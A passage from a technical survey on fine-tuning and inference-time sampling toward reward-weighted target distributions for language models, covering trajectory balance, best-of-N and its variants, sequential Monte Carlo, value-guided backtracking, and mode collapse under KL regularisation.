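where Z_φ is the network's estimate. This loss, known as trajectory balance, comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects step by step with probabilities proportional to given weights.

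The name comes from picturing probability as a fluid. In the three-bit example, 2 units enter at the empty prefix, because Z = 2. Of these, 3/2 flow to the prefix 1, 5/4 continue to 11, and 9/8 reach 111, which is the weight of that string. The policy determines how the flow divides at each prefix. If the amount reaching each complete string equals its weight, the policy samples from the target.

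A program can also check the flow one step at a time. Liu, Ramadge and Adams (2024), in *Generative Marginalization Models*, train one network to estimate the probability of any partly specified string and another to predict the next symbol. They penalise the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of an equation such as

probability of starting with 1 × probability that the next bit is 1 = probability of starting with 11

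For the three-bit target, this is 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8. The models can fill in the positions in any order, so computing the probability of a whole string normally takes one network pass per symbol. Checking single steps avoids the need for all these passes during training.

When a model trains on samples from its current policy, trajectory balance gives the same average update as the KL-penalised policy gradient, up to a constant factor. The learned β log Z_φ(x) then serves only as a baseline. It changes the average update only when the samples come from a different distribution.

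Hu and colleagues, among others, applied GFlowNets to language model fine-tuning before *FlowRL* extended trajectory balance to long mathematical reasoning. *FlowRL* estimates Z with a three-layer network that takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt as input. For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. Training reuses these samples for several updates, with clipped importance weights to correct for changes in the policy since the samples were generated.

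The researchers compared FlowRL with three reinforcement learning algorithms, starting from the Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
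| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |

FlowRL's gains were uneven. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 32B model scored 26.9% when trained with PPO and 24.0% when trained with FlowRL. On the 2023 AMC, another competition, the 7B model trained with FlowRL had the lowest score of the four fine-tuned models. FlowRL led on all three programming benchmarks, and a language model that rated the variety of solutions to AIME problems gave it nearly twice PPO's score. Without importance weights, the 7B FlowRL model's average score fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

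*FlowRL* attributes these results to matching the reward distribution instead of maximising reward, but PPO and GRPO with a KL penalty also aim at a reweighted reference model. FlowRL's loss also has a different optimum from the usual target, because it divides each response's log probabilities by the response's length to keep the gradients from exploding. When all responses have the same length T, the optimum is proportional to π_ref × exp(T × r/β). In the three-bit example, 111 would have a weight of 9³, or 729, and a probability of 99% instead of 56%.

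For long responses, this optimum is close to pure reward maximisation. FlowRL standardises the rewards within each group and multiplies them by 15. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum would then favour a passing response over an equally likely, equally long failing one by a factor of roughly e^30 or more per token. The optimum still preserves the reference model's proportions among passing responses of the same length, which may help diversity. Because FlowRL changed the loss, the effective β and the treatment of old samples together, the comparison doesn't show which of these changes produced the gains.

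### Why fresh samples still help

DPO and RLHF can learn from the same human comparisons. A reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than its training data, and sampling responses from a policy and scoring them with that model can't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks why RLHF, which trains a reward model first, should then give better results than DPO. The paper proves that both methods arrive at the same policy in an idealised case, where the reward network and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

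Their experiments nevertheless found a clear gap between online and offline training. They trained Pythia language models to summarise internet posts and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. Both methods used DPO's loss to make the comparison fair. Offline training used the recorded human comparisons. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons and started from the same network as the offline policy.

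Online training had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training, as judged by GPT-4o, whether the models learned from all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data. Neither method used a policy gradient, so the advantage must have come from the fresh samples and the reward model's rankings.

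Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of training examples barely changed the results, which is evidence against the idea that the extra samples simply made optimisation easier. Online training also still improved the offline policy when all the summaries in the dataset came from a single model. If reward models were better only because they could learn from more varied data, the advantage should have disappeared on such a narrow dataset.

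Another explanation is that the offline data cover too few of the possible responses. Song and colleagues proved earlier that offline methods such as DPO need broader coverage because they can't control what the policy does on responses outside the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap, but they cite studies in which adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples didn't fully close it.

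Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out human comparisons better than networks that had to express a reward as a sum of token log probabilities. DPO's implied rewards did worst. The networks had the same starting point and training data, so expressing a reward through token log probabilities seems to make it harder to learn.

Their explanation is that checking a response is often simpler than writing one. In the three-bit example, a reward model only has to recognise 111, while the policy has to represent the probabilities 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10, which depend on the prefix values 2, 3, 5 and 9. In principle, the rewards and the policy contain the same information. But computing rewards from a policy takes one log ratio per response, while computing the policy from the rewards requires the sums over completions that make sampling hard. DPO's network has to learn the results of those sums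 directly from the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues argue that, with limited comparisons, it is easier to learn a simple reward first and then search only among the policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the policy. This supports the premise that summaries are easier to judge than to write.

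The explanation also predicts that the gap will disappear when checking is as hard as writing, and two experiments supported this. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and online training raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. Judging a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

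Neither experiment rules out the alternatives. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the dataset covers a larger share of them, and the coverage explanation also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model may simply have failed to learn the reference summaries, and inaccurate rankings would make online training useless no matter how hard the summaries were to write. A stronger test would vary how hard summaries are to check while keeping coverage and the reward model's accuracy fixed.

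With a checker, fresh samples have a more direct advantage, because each new response gets a correct score that the dataset didn't contain. In the mathematics experiments of Tang and colleagues, mixing stored responses into the training batches slowed progress, but at the same KL divergence from the reference model, the policy earned about the same reward as with fresh samples alone. Part of the offline disadvantage in that experiment was therefore that the policy moved less far from the reference model in the same number of updates.

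Fresh samples can help even without a reward model or a checker. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) take prefixes of existing texts and sample eight-token continuations from the policy. A frozen copy of the original model converts each continuation into a vector. The reward is higher when this vector is similar to the real continuation's vector and lower when it is similar to the other samples' vectors. The update is still a policy gradient, but all the information about good responses comes from the texts that supervised fine-tuning would use.

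On programming and translation tasks, this method was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning and about as accurate as reinforcement learning with a checker. It also predicted held-out text better than supervised fine-tuning, even though supervised fine-tuning optimises that directly. Jelassi and colleagues changed both the objective and the source of the samples, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the fresh samples alone.

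## Can one sample from the target at generation time, without retraining?

A program can use the reward model while answering a prompt without changing the reference model's weights. The simplest methods have the reference model write several complete responses and use the rewards to choose among them. Other methods score a response while the model is still writing it. These can save a lot of computation, but they need estimates of the prefix value V.

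### Choosing among complete responses

Rejection sampling is exact, and at best the average number of draws per accepted response is the largest ratio of target probability to reference probability, which is 4.5 in the three-bit example. The program accepts each draw with probability exp(r/β)/M, where M must be at least as large as every response's weight, exp(r/β). But nobody knows the highest weight that a neural reward model could produce for a given prompt. If we knew only that no reward in the three-bit example exceeds 5, we would have to set M to e^5, about 148, and the average would rise to 74 draws. If we guessed too low and set M to 3, the program would accept 111 every time and each other string a third of the time, so it would return 111 with probability 30% instead of 56%.

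Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem. The program draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. The number of draws is fixed, and a computer can generate them in parallel. In the three-bit example, the program returns 111 unless all N draws miss it, so the probability is 1 − (7/8)^N:

| N | Probability of 111 | KL from reference | log N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|
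| 4 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.49 | 1.84 |

At N = 6 the result is close to the target's 0.56. At N = 16 the program writes 111 much more often than the target does, and as N grows it approaches a policy that always writes 111.

The formula in the last column comes from ranking the responses by reward. Suppose that no two responses have the same reward and that each one is improbable on its own. Let u be the probability that a draw from the reference model has a lower reward than a given response. For responses drawn from the reference model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-N selects a response if the other N − 1 draws all have lower rewards, so it multiplies the response's reference probability by N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, which is log N +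 (N − 1) × (average of log u). For selected responses, log u averages −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

Ties make the divergence smaller, as the table shows. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound for every prompt. The gap can be large. In the three-bit example, the divergence never exceeds ln 8, about 2.08, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref || best-of-N), by N − 1 − log N. For N = 16 this bound is about 12. It is this large because, without ties, best-of-16 returns a response from the lower half of the ranking with a probability of only 1 in 65,536.

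Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, whereas the target depends on their size, so the two agree only under special conditions. Best-of-N multiplies each reference probability by N × u^(N−1), where u is the response's reward quantile under the reference distribution, while the target multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z(x). These factors are equal if the reward is a constant plus β(N − 1) log u. For responses drawn from the reference, the gap between the maximum reward and a response's reward must then follow an exponential distribution with mean β(N − 1).

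With a pass/fail checker, best-of-N always matches the target for some β, but that β differs between prompts. At N = 16, best-of-N behaves as if passing responses had 16 times the weight of failing ones when the pass rate is one in a thousand, 52 times when it is 1/8, and 65,535 times when it is one half. The same N therefore favors passing responses most strongly on prompts the model already answers well.

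*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) notes that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-N approaches the target asymptotically, but it need not be close for finite N. The paper also describes two variants that come closer. One of them, best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. If rewards under the reference model are uniform between 0 and 1 and the average number of samples is 1/β, the highest reward among the samples has a density proportional to exp(r/β), exactly as under the target, except when the number drawn is zero. For β = 0.2, that happens 0.7% of the time.

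Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). It doesn't need uniform rewards. In the three-bit example it returns 111 with probability 32% at N = 4, 49% at N = 16 and 55% at N = 100, so a larger N brings it closer to the target without overshooting. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that KL(target || soft best-of-N) shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The same selection step also works for other target distributions. Wang and colleagues add a multiple of log π_ref to each candidate's score, which changes the reference model's temperature, and they combine several reward models by adding their weighted scores.

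All these methods choose among responses sampled from the reference model. If the model produces a good response once in a million draws, a program that draws a hundred will almost always return something else.

### Moving from one response to another

Metropolis-Hastings sampling extends the Metropolis algorithm to proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. Let q(y, y') be the probability of proposing y' when the current response is y. In the form that Zhu and Lu give, the program accepts the proposal with probability

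min(1, (π*(y' | x) × q(y', y)) / (π*(y | x) × q(y, y')))

and otherwise keeps y. As before, Z(x) cancels. If the proposals are fresh draws from the reference model, π_ref cancels too, and what remains is exp((r(x, y') − r(x, y))/β).

In the three-bit example, a program that starts from a reference sample has a 12.5% probability of starting with 111. Each step multiplies the gap between its probability of outputting 111 and the target's 56.25% by 7/9. The probability is 52.7% after ten steps and within 0.3 percentage points of the target after twenty. The factor 7/9 equals 1 − 1/4.5, so in this example the ratio 4.5 determines both the speed of convergence and the average number of samples that rejection sampling needs. In the 100-bit version, where one string has a weight of 2^100, that ratio is about 2^99, and neither method finishes in any practical amount of time.

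Smaller changes can help much more when the reward rises gradually. Suppose the reference model generates strings of 100 random bits, and each string is weighted by e raised to its number of 1s. Fresh draws from the reference model contain about 50 ones, while samples from the target contain about 73. The largest ratio of target probability to reference probability is about 3 × 10^16, which makes fresh proposals impractical. A program that proposes flipping one random bit at a time gets close to the target in several hundred steps.

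Single changes work less well for text than for independent bits, because changing one word in a fluent sentence often makes it much less probable under the reference model, so the program rejects most such proposals. The program can instead keep the beginning of the response and have the reference model write a new ending. If it chooses where to cut independently of the text, the acceptance probability again depends only on the two rewards. This works well if good endings are reasonably common after the current beginning. If the response has started badly, the program has to cut near the start and redraw nearly the whole response. It is also impossible to tell from the output whether the process has converged, because the output looks just as settled when the program has never found the best region.

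### Learning prefix values

With exact values of V, a program could generate a sample from the target in a single pass, but developers usually have to train a network to estimate them. In the common method that Rohatgi and colleagues describe, developers draw many complete responses from the reference model and score them. They then train the network to predict each response's final weight, exp(r/β), from each of its prefixes, using squared error as the loss.

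The squared error is smallest when the prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. After the prefix 11 in the three-bit example, half the training responses end with a weight of 9 and half with a weight of 1, so the best prediction is 5, which is V. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the estimate V̂ would converge to V at every prefix that the reference model writes. But the training data come from the reference model, so poor coverage is a problem here too. In the 100-bit version, a million training responses would almost certainly all have a weight of 1, so the network would learn V̂ = 1 everywhere and give no guidance.

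Zhu and Lu list other ways to train V̂. Some use the fact that V(s) is the average of V over the next tokens, and penalise the network when its predictions for neighbouring prefixes violate this. Others train a classifier to tell prefixes of target samples from prefixes of reference samples. The classifier estimates the ratio of a prefix's probability under the target to its probability under the reference, which is V(s)/Z(x). For the prefix 11, this ratio is 5/8 divided by 1/4, or 5/2. Samples from the target are scarce, so these methods must also approximate those samples.

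Once V̂ exists, a program can compute π_ref × V̂ for every token in the vocabulary, normalise the results and sample a token. When each step is a whole sentence, there are too many candidates to list, but the program can use rejection sampling at each step. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for rewards where r/β lies between −B and B. Accepting each proposed step with probability V̂/e^B gives exact samples from the distribution that V̂ defines, but it may take up to e^(2B) proposals per step, which is about 400 when B = 3.

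They improve on this by learning a separate limit for each prefix. In the three-bit example, a program that always divided by the largest value, 9, would need nine proposals on average for every bit after the first 0, although all continuations there have the same value. With a limit of 1 after a 0, it would accept every proposal. A learned limit is sometimes too low, which distorts the probabilities slightly, and developers choose how often to allow this. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the method reached about the same alignment as best-of-N with a seventh of the calls to the pretrained model, and it needed 12.5 times fewer calls than ordinary rejection sampling. On LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion, it used 20 to 40% fewer calls than best-of-N in a test with a fixed prompt. Neither experiment used an ordinary token-by-token model, though the theory covers such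 models.

### How small errors add up

A program that relies on V̂ at every step can drift far from the target even if V̂ is nearly right everywhere. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with an example in which the reference model writes H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a response passes if it contains no c. The target is therefore uniform over all strings of a's and b's. Each remaining letter has a 2/3 chance of not being c, so V after h letters is (2/3)^(H−h) if no c has appeared and 0 otherwise.

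Suppose V̂ is exact except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a. At each position, the program then chooses a over the other permitted letter with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. For ε = 0.1, this probability is 52.4%. The difference is hard to detect from a single letter, but the errors all favor a, so they add up. In a string of 10,000 letters, correct sampling gives about 5,000 a's with a standard deviation of 50, whereas the program produces about 5,238.

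The excess of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only with √H. The total variation distance from the target therefore grows roughly in proportion to ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. For ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 at 100 letters, 0.37 at 400 and 0.98 at 10,000. Keeping it small at greater lengths would require the error in V̂ to shrink in proportion to 1/√H.

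In a second example from the same paper, the reward counts the 1s in a random bit string, and V̂ for a prefix is the true value of the prefix one bit shorter. This estimate is always within a factor of two of V. But V̂ doesn't reflect a bit until after the program has picked it, so both candidates for the next bit get the same V̂, and the program picks between them at random.

These failures occur only when V̂ is inconsistent with itself. If V̂ at each prefix is exactly the average of V̂ over the next tokens, then V̂ is the correct prefix value for some slightly different reward. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a response then cancels every intermediate V̂, so errors don't accumulate. A value computed from the ratio of two language models' probabilities has this property automatically, but training a network by regression doesn't enforce it. Rohatgi and colleagues offer this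 property as an explanation for an earlier finding that such implicit values seem to guide generation better than separately trained ones.

Zhu and Lu measure the inconsistency with a one-step error, or Bellman error. It is the largest ε for which V̂ at some prefix differs from its average at the next step by a factor of 1 + ε. They prove that guided generation over T steps is within a total variation distance of 2Tε of the target. For this bound to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 over 100 steps, ε would have to be at most 0.0005.

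Using V̂ to search for a single good response can fail even when V̂ is exact. Beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes, extends each of them and retains the ones with the highest values. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a reward on strings of H random bits where every string that starts with 1 gets a small reward of 2^(1−H/2). A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its second half is all 0s, and no reward otherwise. Up to the middle of the string, prefixes that start with 1 have twice the average reward of those that start with 0. Unless beam search keeps exponentially many prefixes, it therefore discards those that start with 0 and ends with the small reward. Sampling in proportion to the same values gets an average reward of at least 1/3, because it chooses 0 as the first bit some of the time.

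### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many partial responses, called particles, in parallel. At each step, the reference model extends every particle, and the algorithm weights each one by V̂ of its new prefix divided by V̂ of its old one. It then samples a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, which tends to copy promising prefixes and drop poor ones.

With eight particles, exact values and typical luck, the three-bit example runs as follows:

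1. The reference model starts four particles with 0 and four with 1. V changes from 2 to 1 for the former and from 2 to 3 for the latter, so the weights are 1/2 and 3/2. After resampling, about six of the eight particles start with 1.
2. The reference model extends three of these six to 11 and three to 10, with weights of 5/3 and 1/3. The two particles that start with 0 keep a weight of 1. After resampling, about five of the eight are 11.
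3. Half of the particles at 11 become 111, with a weight of 9/5, and the other half become 110, with a weight of 1/5. After resampling, an average of 4.5 of the eight particles are 111, which is the target's 9/16.

The final step uses the true weight exp(r/β) rather than an estimate. The weights along any surviving particle's path multiply to this final weight divided by V̂ of the empty prefix, because the intermediate values cancel. The effect of errors in V̂ on the samples therefore disappears as the number of particles grows. With a limited number, these errors can still skew the samples, because resampling may permanently remove a prefix that V̂ undervalues before its good endings appear.

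Zhu and Lu calculate how many particles are enough. Suppose V̂ changes by at most a factor of L per step and its one-step error is at most ε. To come within a total variation distance of δ, it is sufficient to use

L^6 × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

particles. If ε stays fixed, this number grows exponentially with the length T. If ε is at most 1/T, the exponential factor stays below e^6, about 400, and the total running time is of order L^6 × T²/δ. The guarantee is still generous. For L = 2, T = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula asks for about 12 million particles.

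Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Zhu and Lu prove a lower bound for samplers that are guided by a V̂ whose one-step error is at most ε and that query the language model at every prefix of the response they return. The worst-case running time of these samplers grows at least like (1 + ε)^(2T/3), which is about 4 × 10^27 for ε = 0.1 and T = 1,000. One-step errors of 10% can compound along a response until V̂ at the start is wrong by an enormous factor. But if V̂ is exact for complete responses and its one-step error is at most 1/T, it is within a factor of e of V everywhere, because (1 + 1/T)^T is always less than e.

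Halving δ doubles the number of particles this method needs. Zhu and Lu also analyse a combination of guided generation and Metropolis-Hastings that avoids this doubling. At every step, the program draws a pool of candidates from the reference model, selects one in proportion to V̂ and records the pool's average value. Once the response is complete, the program uses the recorded averages to calculate an exact correction for having used V̂, and accepts or rejects the whole response accordingly. If V̂ were exact and the pools were very large, it would accept nearly every response. The number of repetitions grows only with log(1/δ), although the pools bring the total running time to about L × T³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

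### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB), which can delete part of a response and try again, as people do when they notice that a sentence has gone wrong. VGB treats all prefixes as a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and complete responses at the leaves. It moves through the tree at random, with exact probabilities for continuing or backtracking.

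At a prefix s, the program can delete the last token or add a new one. Deleting has weight V̂(s), and adding token t has weight π_ref(t | x, s) × V̂(s + t). The program normalises these weights and draws a move. Half the time it stays at s instead, because otherwise the length would alternate between even and odd and the distribution over prefixes would never converge.

In the three-bit example with exact values, the options at the prefix 1 are:

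| Move | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| delete the 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| add 0 | 1/2 × 1 | 1/12 |
| add 1 | 1/2 × 5 | 5/12 |

When the response is complete, the only possible move is to delete its last token. After a fixed number of steps, the program stops. It returns the current response if that response is complete, and otherwise starts again.

In the long run, these weights make the program add a token t to a prefix s as often as it deletes t from s + t, and both frequencies are proportional to π_ref(s + t | x) × V̂(s + t). A complete response connects only to the prefix one token shorter, and its V̂ is the true weight exp(r/β). The program therefore visits complete responses in proportion to π_ref × exp(r/β), which is the target, whatever values V̂ assigns to unfinished prefixes.

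Suppose V̂ for the prefix 11 is 1 instead of 5. The program then adds a second 1 less often than it should. When it does reach 11, the weights are 1 for deleting, 1/2 for adding 0 and 9/2 for adding 1, so it moves to 111 next with probability 75%. This higher chance of moving on to 111 offsets the rarer visits to 11, and 111 still turns up nine times as often as 000. Errors in V̂ affect only how long the process takes.

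Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this time is moderate if V̂ is always within a constant factor of V and the final rewards are exact. Each run takes on the order of H² steps for responses of H tokens and ends on a complete response with probability of order 1/H, so the total grows like H³. Making the program stay longer at complete responses reduces the total to H². The three-letter example and the delayed values both meet the condition on V̂, which stays within a factor of two of V. The random walk comes from Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum, who used it in 1989 to turn approximate counting into accurate sampling.

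A learned V̂ may not be within a constant factor of the true value at every prefix, so Rohatgi and colleagues also study a V̂ that is accurate on average over prefixes of target samples. The guarantee is then much weaker. For most responses that the target favours, VGB's probability is lower than the target's by at most a factor proportional to H, and the number of steps grows like H^5.

Even this average is hard to control in training, because regression on reference samples controls the average error on those samples instead. If the target favours prefixes that the reference model rarely generates, V̂ can be useless on them and still have a tiny average error on reference samples. A small absolute error isn't enough either. When only one string of 100 bits passes, V is at most 2^−50 throughout the first half, so V̂ = 0 is accurate to 15 decimal places there but doesn't help the program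 choose the next bit. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if V̂ is only guaranteed to have a small average error on reference samples, or only a small absolute error, no efficient algorithm can come close to the target in general.

Their experiments compare VGB mainly with guided generation that never backtracks:

- **Three letters.** With trained values in place of the artificial errors, VGB's samples had a lower KL divergence from the target, and its advantage grew with the length of the strings.
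- **Parity.** At many positions V depended on whether a count was odd or even, which networks find hard to learn, while other positions revealed the answer afterwards. VGB found passing responses in less time, especially at greater lengths.
- **Brackets.** A small transformer had learned to write balanced brackets, mostly square ones, and had to complete a prefix of 16 round ones. The competitors were best-of-N and rejection sampling applied to blocks of tokens, with many combinations of settings. None of them beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.
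- **Python tests.** Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a function. VGB's distribution of lengths was closer to the target, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The types of objects in the tests and the share of distinct tests differed little between the methods.
- **Avoiding a letter.** The same model wrote 32 tokens without the letter "e". There was no trained V̂, only a check for the letter and a fixed guess at how often the model would slip. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those of a program that simply blocks the letter at each step.

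To save time, the tested program returns the first complete response it reaches, unlike the one in the theorems. That response would follow the target distribution if the values were exact, but it may not with learned values, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave the size of this bias as an open question. The improvements mostly required extra computation, and the language models were small. The results support the claim that backtracking corrects errors in V̂, but they don't establish that it is worth the extra computation for a large chatbot.

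### The price of approximate values

Backtracking needs about n² look-ups of approximate prefix probabilities to generate n tokens. In 2010 Thomas Hayes and Sinclair asked whether another method could do better. Golowich and colleagues proved that none can, apart from logarithmic factors. For some targets on n bits, any program that samples within a total variation distance of 1/10 from the target needs at least on the order of n²/(log n)² look-ups, even if the look-ups are exact for complete strings. In effect, approximation errors add almost n look-ups per token.

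The bound applies to the number of look-ups, not waiting time. Versions of sequential Monte Carlo also need about n² look-ups, but they can do these in about n rounds, with the look-ups in each round running in parallel.

The proof relies on a huge range of possible targets. If the program knows that the target belongs to a limited list F, it can use each look-up to rule out candidates. Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm whose number of look-ups grows like n × √(log |F|), times the vocabulary size and some smaller factors. For a list of 2^n targets, that is about n^1.5 look-ups instead of n².

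A simplified version averages all the distributions on the list and writes a response from this average. At each step, it compares the average's probability for a prefix with the look-up. If the look-up is much higher, the correct distribution must be one that gives the prefix far more than the average probability. At most half of the list can do so, and the program discards the rest. It can halve the list at most log₂|F| times. Once such large gaps are rare, the average is close enough to the target for rejection sampling to remove the remaining error.

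Suppose the list contains eight targets over three-bit strings, each favouring a different string, and the look-ups are exact. The average of the eight is uniform, so it gives the prefix 11 a probability of 1/4. The look-up returns 5/8, 2.5 times as much. Only the targets that favour 110 or 111 give the prefix that probability, so a single comparison eliminates the other six candidates.

Golowich and colleagues present the algorithm as a model of test-time training, in which a program updates a language model's weights while it works on one problem. The averaged distribution represents the language model, and each surprise is an update. The algorithm is impractical as it stands because it has to go through the entire list of candidates, and a list of 2^n is far too long. The minimum number of look-ups needed is also unknown. For lists of moderate size, the proven lower bound grows like √(log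 |F|), which is about a factor of n below the number the algorithm uses.

### The methods compared

In this table, the coverage ratio is the largest value of π*/π_ref over complete responses. The compute figures exclude logarithmic factors and the training of V̂.

| Method | What it needs | Does it sample from the target? | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | rewards, an upper limit on the weights | exactly | draws equal to the coverage ratio if the limit is tight |
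| Best-of-N | rewards | only for special reward distributions | N draws |
| Soft best-of-N | rewards | increasingly closely as N grows | N draws |
| Metropolis-Hastings with fresh draws | rewards | in the limit of many steps | steps in proportion to the coverage ratio |
| Guided generation, exact V | V for every candidate token | exactly | one pass, n steps |
| Guided generation, learned V̂ | V̂ | no, and errors can grow with length | one pass, n steps |
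| Sequential Monte Carlo | V̂ with one-step errors of order 1/n, rewards | in the limit of many particles | order n²/δ for an error of δ |
| Guided generation with Metropolis-Hastings | V̂ with one-step errors of order 1/n, rewards | in the limit of many repetitions | order n³ |
| VGB | V̂ within a constant factor of V, rewards | in the limit of many steps | order n² to n³ |
| Elimination from a known list F | approximate prefix probabilities, the list | to any chosen accuracy | order n√(log \|F\|) look-ups, but computation that grows with the length of the list |

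## How closely do fine-tuned models match the target?

Fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than the models they started from. This may be because the target is narrow, so even a perfectly trained policy would give similar answers, or because training missed part of a broader target. Developers can widen a narrow target only by changing the reward, β or the reference model. If training missed part of the target, they need better exploration or another training method.

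### How the target becomes narrow

The probability ratio of two responses under the target equals their ratio under the reference model times exp(reward gap/β). A reward gap of 1 multiplies the ratio by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 485 million when β = 0.05.

Suppose 110 in the three-bit example has a reward of 2, slightly below the ln 9 of 111. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would prefer 111 to 110 only 55% of the time. At β = 1, the target gives 111 a probability of 40% and 110 a probability of 33%. At β = 0.05, the probabilities are 98% and 2%, so the target almost excludes 110 even though judges would consider it nearly as good as 111.

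GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that losing variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. If two responses are equally likely before fine-tuning and β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response about 10^43 times as likely as the other in the target distribution.

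A checker gives every passing response the same reward, so the exponential factor in the ratio of two passing responses' target probabilities is 1, and the ratio is the same as under the reference model. If 110 and 111 both pass and the reference model is 99 times as likely to write 111, so is the target. Lowering β makes failing responses less likely, but the ratio between 110 and 111 is the same at every β.

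When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely under the target. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model gave a log probability of −4.05 to a response with a reward of 0.75, and −5.95 to a response with a reward of 1. The two are equally likely under the target when β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. Consistent with this, the trained policy's more likely response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

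Some developers penalise the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref || π), instead of KL(π || π_ref), hoping to preserve more variety. The optimum then becomes β × π_ref(y | x)/(Λ − r(x, y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the original three-bit example with β = 1, this change raises the probability of 111 from 56% to 63%. Responses with equal rewards still have the same probability ratio as under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty doesn't follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence from any fixed target, so the usual intuition that forward KL covers all modes doesn't apply.

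### A target that treats good responses equally

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all responses above a chosen threshold. The program picks an anchor z, the good response that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every other good response y the reward

r(x, z) + β log(π_ref(z | x)/π_ref(y | x))

The second term exactly offsets the reference model's preference for z. If the reference model is 99 times as likely to write 111 as 110 and β = 1, the reward of 110 rises by ln 99, about 4.6, and the target gives both strings the same probability.

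This target may not exist for text without a length limit. A correct solution remains correct when the model adds an irrelevant sentence, so infinitely many responses can pass, and they can't all have the same positive probability. In practice, the program chooses the anchor from the current batch and training stops early. MARA then pushes the policy towards the rarer good responses among those it already writes.

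GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run across many values of β ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The target under the ordinary penalty keeps the base model's ratio between 1 and 2. It doesn't explain why runs dropped one answer completely, let alone why a few settled on the less likely one, so training error must have contributed to the collapse.

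In a second experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on chat prompts with a learned reward model, and its answers to creative questions were then scored with another reward model.

| Method | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| REINFORCE Leave-One-Out | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
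| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the test reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds, so only the forward version is clearly ahead. Neither version recovers the base model's semantic diversity. In a third experiment, on drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a standard algorithm across four comparisons, two of them statistically significant, but the molecules were not more varied in overall structure.

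### What the policy never samples

The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own responses. If the good responses have a combined probability of one in a million, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 9.5% chance of including one. Until one appears, training has no reward data to distinguish them from other responses the policy hasn't written.

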